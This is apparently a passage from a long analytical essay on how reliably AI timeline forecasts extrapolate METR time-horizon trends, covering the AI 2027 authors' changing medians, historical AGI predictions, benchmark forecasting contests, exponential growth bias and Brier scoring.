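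One of titotal's objections to AI 2027's timelines model concerned its starting doubling time of 4.5 months. METR's first paper had found a doubling time of three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, half the long-run figure. Titotal argued that a forecaster should estimate the long-run rate, because growth under Moore's law was often temporarily faster or slower. METR had also warned that the new training methods might give only a one-time boost.

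One reason to rely on recent data is that older data may describe a process that no longer exists. If developers have switched to a better way of training models, GPT-2's horizon is little help in predicting the next few years. The fast rate has also held in later data. In January 2026 one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its publication. That is one doubling about every three and a half months, the rate METR had already measured for 2024 and 2025.

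This is better evidence than a good fit to already known data points. It counts against the idea that the speed-up was only noise, but a rate that has lasted two years may not last another five. A forecaster can avoid choosing a convenient window by fixing the years in advance or by publishing the forecast dates for several windows.

### Errors that accumulate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far technological trends usually stray from their past course. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts of past costs as if they didn't know what came next, and checked them against the records. Each forecast used six years of data and reached up to 20 years ahead.

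They treated progress as a *random walk with drift*. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y next year = y this year + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. In this model, a shock permanently changes the level from which later progress starts. A straight line fitted to the logarithms assumes instead that the cost will return to the line after a bad year.

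The uncertainty band around a fitted trend line is usually too narrow. People often base its width on the distances between the line and the past points, but they chose the line to make those distances small. They also assume that future points will scatter around the same line, when the trend itself may change over time. Farmer and Lafond cite earlier research that found intervals made this way are too narrow.

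For a forecast τ years ahead, based on the last m yearly changes, their formula is

average squared error / K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the drift from limited data, because a small error in the yearly rate adds up year after year. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K as well. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of K:

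| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

In the tests, errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next. They added a parameter for this persistence and chose its value to match the errors, so the final formula agrees with them partly because it was fitted to them. But a single value worked for forecasts of almost every length up to 20 years, which the fitting didn't guarantee.

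One forecast applied the improved formula to 33 years of solar panel prices. Its central estimate was that prices would fall about 10% a year from 2013, but it still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Someone who simply extended a line through the same prices would have given that outcome almost no chance.

Longer records improved their forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. This supports fitting the trend to METR's whole series. But that series covers only seven years, and a longer record may not help when a technology's methods have just changed.

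The choice of technologies probably makes the errors look smaller than those a real forecaster would face. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether to include it, and dropped 13 that weren't clearly improving, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster halfway through those records couldn't have known which to leave out.

Their results give a very rough idea of the uncertainty in METR's trend. Technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more. If time horizons followed that pattern, seven years of data and a 196-day doubling time would give the February 2028 date a typical error of 11 to 18 months. The two figures come from different ways of fitting the relationship between speed and fluctuation. Time horizons have grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved, so this estimate assumes the pattern holds beyond the range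 of the data.

### Doubt about the curve itself

Farmer and Lafond's bands allow the growth rate to wander, but they still assume that growth is exponential on average. The possibility of an S-curve or a superexponential adds uncertainty that these bands leave out. How much depends on the distance to the threshold. All the curves below start at 12 hours in February 2026 with a doubling time of 131 days:

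| Threshold | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter | S-curve with a 334-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | June 2027 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| Work-year | September 2028 | January 2028 | Never |
| 1,000 work-years | April 2032 | February 2029 | Never |

The three curves give dates only six months apart for a work-month task, a smaller gap than METR's different doubling times produce. But for a task of a thousand work-years, the choice of curve changes the date more than all the measurement errors combined.

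A forecaster can include this doubt by giving each curve a probability:

P(threshold by date) = sum of [P(curve) × P(threshold by date, given the curve)]

Suppose someone gives the exponential a weight of 70%, a superexponential 15%, and an S-curve that never reaches a work-month 15%. If the chances of reaching a work-month by mid-June 2027 under these three curves are 50%, 80% and zero, the overall chance is 47%. The overall chance can't rise above 85% for any later date, so this person should never be 90% confident that a work-month will be reached by a given date.

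The weights are judgements, and they can change a lot. Lifland told AXRP that he now puts about 90% on superexponential growth and 10% on exponential or slower growth. The equal weights in the original model partly reflected other people's disagreement and the lack of data to settle the question. His range of dates can therefore fairly express his own uncertainty and still look far too early to someone who starts with other weights.

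### A likely year is not a deadline

People often quote a single year from such a range without saying what it means. It could be the *mode*, which is the most likely year, or the *median*, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. It could also be a confident deadline, by which they think the event will almost certainly have happened.

The most likely date for a milestone, the median date and the date by which a forecaster is 90% confident it will have arrived can be years apart, because a milestone can be delayed indefinitely but can't arrive before today. Suppose a forecaster's median wait is three years, with a long tail of later dates (the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7). The most likely date is then less than two years away, but the milestone has only about a 24% chance of arriving in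 the twelve months around it. The 90% date is more than seven years away.

The year in AI 2027's title is close to a mode. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published in April 2025. Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 partly because they still considered it one of the most likely years. Lifland told AXRP that another reason was that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

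Several newspapers later reported that the authors had pushed back their prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says these articles exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with new medians or model outputs. It also denies that the authors were ever confident of 2027. But it acknowledges that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently. The single year in the title *AI 2027* also made the mistake easy to make.

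A simulation runs the model thousands of times, drawing a new value for each uncertain input each time, and its median result can differ from the result of a single run with every input at its median. titotal notes that when two skewed delays of this kind are added, the median of the total is longer than the sum of the two medians. A single run with the best guess for every input can therefore give a date earlier than the forecaster's own median.

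Some predictions don't come with a probability. Redwood Research points out that it is unclear how likely Anthropic thought powerful AI was by early 2027 when it predicted this, though "we expect" suggests more than 50%. If that date passes without such systems, the prediction will have been a serious mistake for someone who gave it a 95% chance, but not for someone who gave it 55%.

### How the authors' dates moved

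The AI 2027 team has published enough of its median dates for AGI that anyone can see how they have changed. The team uses "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Time of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
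| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. In August he gave his new median after a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and in November he wrote that events seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved to 2033 after corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and then to 2035 after early results from the new model.

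The dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier.

Most of the reasons for the revised forecast were new measurements. METR had enlarged its set of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast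 about six months earlier.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. It had added two methods that don't use time horizons. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift minus one grows exponentially, the wait is

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

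Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028.

This method is also very sensitive to its inputs. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while Kokotajlo takes 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With his other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

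All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for more confidence, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same people chose the inputs, and the team admits that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland had seen the results of a simple version of the uplift method before he set his inputs for the full one. All three methods also rely on the same model of how computing power will grow and algorithms will improve, so an error there would affect every date.

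*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found a similar problem with older technologies. It compared forecasts that extend the trend in cost over time with forecasts based on how much of a product people have made. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that either was right.

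A forecaster who never changes a date in response to evidence isn't using the evidence. A good forecaster also can't know in advance which way the next change will go, because they should already have made any change they could predict. The authors' median dates have moved both later and earlier. The April 2026 change looks like proper updating, since it mostly followed new measurements.

The changes made in 2025 look less good. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row between January 2025 and January 2026. Four moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that he was adjusting too slowly. The reasons for the changes are more informative. Part of Lifland's two-year change in July came from correcting his own model, and the uncertainty in April should already have allowed for such errors.

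The two versions of the original model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong in ways he hadn't noticed. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate, which suggests that the simulations gave too narrow a range and that he was right to distrust them. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead made a similar adjustment to the new model's results, lowering the chance of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

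AI Futures Project says that another year of measurements should narrow the range on average, but that the range could widen if progress turns out slower than expected. Later dates are harder to pin down, partly because computing power and research staff will probably be growing more slowly by then.

The August forecasts also changed the meaning of the dates, which now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without government intervention to slow it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and some of the forecasters were already assuming it. Anyone who wants an unconditional date has to add their own estimate of delays from regulation, accidents and deliberate pauses.

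### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal thinks the original timelines model should not have had the influence it did. What worries titotal most is the combination of a gripping story with research that looks rigorous, because some readers made serious life decisions based on what was really a toy model. Titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI, and warns against choices that would backfire badly if the forecast is wrong.

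The authors defended their model by arguing that including guesses is better than leaving things out. Publishing the code also let titotal find errors that would have stayed hidden in a private hunch. These are good reasons to publish a model, but they give less support for putting its most dramatic year in the title.

A writer on AI policy admired titotal's critique but disagreed with its conclusion. The writer argued that most people do too little about AI rather than too much. Readers who reacted to AI 2027 mostly hedged in reasonable ways, such as saving less for a few years or postponing children. People who carry on as before are also relying on a forecast, usually unstated, that not much will change. In policy, there may be no plan that works for every date. Someone who expects AGI within a few years should try to influence governments now, while someone who expects it in thirty might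 do better to spend a decade building expertise.

How much the disagreement over the date matters depends on the decision the forecast is used for. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of needing it is greater than C/L. A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it prevents is therefore worth taking at any probability above 5%. If the precaution is against AGI arriving by 2030, it makes no difference whether the true chance is 15% or 40%, and even a poor model is good enough if it correctly puts the chance above 5%.

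A choice between two careers, however, may be right if the probability is 40% and wrong if it is 15%, and the original model couldn't reliably distinguish between the two. If short and long timelines call for different plans, as the policy writer argues, the errors titotal found matter more. The writer also concedes that in policy, a false alarm might do more harm than a late response, because people who warn of a danger that doesn't arrive on time may find it harder to be heard later.

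## How dated predictions have fared

People have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, which is long enough to check some of them. In the best-known failure, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the sources of many early AI predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and Simon was wrong by decades either way.

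In context, his claim was more modest than it sounds. He expected people to keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving others face to face. He had made a clearer prediction in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after that prediction.

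Simon had no measured trend to extend, because nobody had a measure of machine ability, and he called the basis for his job forecasts "armchair analysis". He also wasn't typical of his field. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years. Another 42% expected them to take more than 50 years, a figure few people quote because cautious guesses are less interesting.

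### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A larger collection of predictions should be less distorted by famous failures. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year given a 50% probability.

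The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of their predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably contained the same errors as the failed ones. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

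The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at the prediction, and had taken the label "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake.

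Grace's team at AI Impacts had grouped forecasters by the work they did, and the groups' predictions differed. By Armstrong's count, 54% of the predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which contains 65 predictions after the removal of duplicates and other unsuitable entries, shows a similar gap. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on human-level AI and 2051 for other AI researchers.

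AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2011, all three of the 1980 dates have passed, two of the 1990 dates and one of the 2000 dates. Half of the failed predictions are then ten-year ones, compared with a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time horizons than the rest even if people's forecasting habits haven't changed, so a close match between the two groups isn't evidence that they have the same faults.

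Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, which suggests that people weren't learning much from the passing years. AI Impacts notes that this isn't conclusive, because someone who was reasonably uncertain about the date could still expect the same remaining wait after years had passed without AI.

The collection can't show how accurate AI predictions are, since its median predicted date is 2030. It also isn't a fair sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than people who answer surveys.

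Most of the predictions weren't based on trends, which is the worst problem with using them to judge extrapolation. Of the original 95, 62 are labeled "expert authority", meaning that the person relied on their own intuition or somebody else's. The only three predictions made between 1971 and 1992 did extend a trend in computing power, but three cases are too few to establish a track record.

### Contests with a closing date

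Forecasting contests avoid most of these problems, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and record every answer. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group offered prizes for predicting the best scores that would be reached on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
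| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The error on MATH, now a standard example of how people underestimate AI, depended on the contest's closing date. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, came out that day, and the best score until then was about 7%. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have overestimated progress.

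The following year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his own registered forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. He ranked AI experts from a separate tournament next, followed by that tournament's superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on other topics. In their first round, the superforecasters had given a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, but it reached 69.6% in June 2023. Steinhardt based the ranking on only two benchmarks, and his own forecasts were among those he ranked.

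More recent expert forecasts have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, executives, economists and superforecasters. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute judged from recent benchmark scores that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months before the April and May 2026 survey.

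The median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The same experts guessed too low on benchmarks, but that doesn't prove 2050 is too late, because some of them may think high scores matter less than others do.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives some evidence that forecasters' near-term accuracy can be unrelated to their long-term views. It covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had worked in AI for only a few years, if at all, and half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

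| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
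| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, and the SWE-bench forecast may have been more accurate than it looks. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 82 of the set's 500 problems. A system that failed those problems and solved all the others would score under 84%.

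The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by nearly half but expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Those who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Predicting next year's scores correctly therefore shows some skill at reading trends, but it doesn't show that a forecaster is right about what follows from high scores.

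### Predictions that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have sometimes expected too much of AI and sometimes too little. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' survey forecasts with what had happened by 2023. The researchers expected machines to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, but neither had happened. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python only in 2026, but it did so in 2021. Results on one kind of task therefore can't show whether experts generally expect too much or too little.

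Forecasts on larger sets of questions show no strong bias either way. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of them had answers by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). Prieto also found no evidence that top forecasters and AI safety experts expected too much or too little progress on a separate set of questions, 34 of which had answers.

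The Metaculus forecast for when "weakly general" AI will arrive has moved later during a period of rapid progress. In early 2024 the crowd's median was around 2026, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. The question requires a single system to complete several tasks, including passing a demanding Turing test and exploring every room of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. AI companies have little commercial reason to build a system that does all of them. The later date may reflect the wording of the question as much as the state of AI, although forecasters were working from the same wording in 2024.

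### METR's line, one year on

Only data collected after a trend forecast was made can properly test it. METR's central projection, published in March 2025, was that time horizons would double every 207 days and reach one work-month in mid-2029. Counting back from mid-2029 at that rate gives the horizon the projection implied for any earlier date. The table compares these implied horizons with METR's later measurements. It also includes a projection at the faster rate METR had found for 2024 and 2025, one doubling every three and a half months, starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025.

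| Model | Line since 2019 | Rate of 2024–2025 | Measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 12.5 hours | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.2 hours | 19 hours | At least 16 hours |

The long-run line failed this test badly. It doesn't reach 12 hours until May 2027, 15 months after Claude Opus 4.6 did. METR's 80% interval for reaching the work-month was about two years wide, which allows an error of roughly a year either way on a date more than four years away. The line was off by more than that after eleven months.

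Changes in METR's tasks and methods explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. METR's lowest alternative estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 hours and 20 minutes, which would still put the model seven months ahead of the line.

The faster rate predicted both results well. Growth stayed close to exponential, as METR had assumed, but the rate from the longest record was too slow, although a forecaster in March 2025 could have defended using either rate.

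### How AI 2027 graded itself

The scenario AI 2027 made many dated claims about 2025, and its authors have since compared them with events. AI Futures Project put the speed of real events at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and later nearer 75%. A pace of this kind is a ratio of times:

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time the world takes to reach it

If a benchmark score that the scenario places six months after publication takes nine months to arrive, progress is at 67% of the scenario's pace. The authors also use the overall figure to project dates. AI 2027, published in April 2025, has AI systems automating coding about 23 months later. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until about March 2028, and at 75% it would take 31 months, until November 2027.

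The people who made the predictions also graded them. They decided which claims to count, how to interpret the vague ones and how to average the results, and each decision could favour them even if they didn't intend to mislead. An outsider could easily get a different percentage from the same scenario.

The projection is also weak because it assumes that the pace will stay the same. The scenario's 2025 mostly continues existing trends, and its extraordinary claims come later, when AI systems speed up their own development. If that feedback turns out weak, events will fall further behind the scenario. Progress at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace in 2025 is a good result for the early part of the scenario but hardly tests the rest.

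### Why people guess too low

FAI attributes the repeated underestimation of AI to "exponential blindness". Psychologists call this *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how quickly an exponential grows. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later.

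In one experiment on exponential growth, participants had to predict a yearly series five years past its last value, 148. Each value was about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer was about 22,000. Someone who adds the last yearly increase, 93, five times gets 613, which is less than 3% of that. In experiments like this, two thirds of the participants often gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth made the errors larger. Explaining exponential growth to people beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with it.

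Later researchers found the same bias outside the laboratory. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) found that American households underestimated how fast savings grow with compound interest, and that those with the strongest bias borrowed more and saved less. In experiments early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and two colleagues (2020) found that Americans saw the growth in cases as closer to linear than it was.

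Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) tested whether the way growth is described affects how well people estimate its effects. In their scenario, about a thousand infections grow to a million in thirty days, and participants estimated how many cases a slower spread would avoid. Most drastically underestimated the number, but they did better when told that cases doubled every three days than when told that cases grew by 26% a day. METR's practice of reporting doubling times may therefore help readers a little.

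The bias can easily affect intuitions about AI. Time horizons rose from 1.5 to 12 hours in the year to February 2026. Someone who expects the same increase in hours over the next year will predict about 22 hours for February 2027, while doubling every 131 days would give 83.

But the experiments tested whether people can extend a given pattern, while disputes about AI are often over whether the pattern will continue. A person who predicts 22 hours may have failed to imagine exponential growth, or may have good reasons to expect a slowdown.

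The bias also doesn't explain some of the errors in the contests. The MATH score jumped from 7% to 50% with one model, which no smooth curve through the earlier scores would have predicted. Many of the people who underestimated AI revenue already expected it to grow two- or threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Shannon wrote in 1963 that people tend to project the future along a straight line when technology grows exponentially, and that they also can't foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes.

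### Scoring a dated prediction

A forecast with a probability can earn a score. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed included three suitable questions, on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in a given area. The median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to create chemical, biological or nuclear threats. All three ratings went up, so the score is

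(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26

That is slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, even though two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The 30% forecast accounts for nearly two thirds of the total. But three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

Predictions of a single distant event are harder to score fairly, because the sceptic looks better every year until it happens. Suppose that two forecasters give these probabilities for automated coding by the end of each year, and that it arrives in 2028:

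| By the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 5% | 0 |
| 2027 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2028 | 70% | 30% | 1 |
| 2029 | 80% | 45% | 1 |

At the start of 2028, the early forecaster's average score is 0.15 and the late forecaster's is 0.01, where lower is better. Two years later the averages are 0.11 and 0.20, and the early forecaster has won. Counting the AI predictions that have failed so far also favors late forecasts, because a prediction that AI is far away can't fail yet.

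### What a missed deadline refutes

A missed date counts more against a forecaster who was more confident in it. The strength of the evidence between two forecasters is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to a miss. The early forecaster in the table gave a 50% chance that 2027 would end without automated coding, and the late one gave 85%, so a miss would favour the late forecaster by only 1.7 to 1. If the early forecaster had given a miss only a 5% chance, the ratio would be 17 to 1. AI Futures Project says its authors were never confident of 2027, so a miss would be mild evidence against them and much stronger evidence against anyone who had quoted the date as a certainty.

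A missed prediction also doesn't show which premise was wrong. Von Foerster's date failed because growth slowed. Computers mastered chess, but thirty years later than Simon predicted. Many early AI researchers were also wrong to think that a program able to master chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, since general intelligence didn't follow. Neither mistake shows that human-level machines are impossible.

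A correct prediction can rest on bad reasoning. Steinhardt checked for this by writing down his reasons along with his forecasts. Most of the likely sources of improvement he listed for MATH did contribute, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too, and had assumed that only some of the improvements would happen. He judged his reasoning "good but not great".

### Predictions that can't fail

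Many predictions are never shown to be right or wrong. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead but learned little, partly because many were too vague to judge. Simon said in 1957 that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future", which sets no deadline. In 1977 John McCarthy estimated that human-level AI would take five to 500 years. That range may have honestly reflected his uncertainty, but its upper limit was too distant for anyone then alive to see it pass.

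Even a precise question can become impossible to answer. Another question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April. Likewise, METR may have no measurement to settle a prediction of a month-long time horizon for 2027.

Forecasters can also avoid failed predictions by repeatedly postponing the date. I. J. Good predicted in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and by 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date was 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970.

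I. J. Good published each of his predicted dates, so anyone can compare them. People misjudge a forecaster's record when they treat the newest date as the only one. Each old forecast needs to keep its original probability and definition of the outcome, and to be scored when its own deadline passes.
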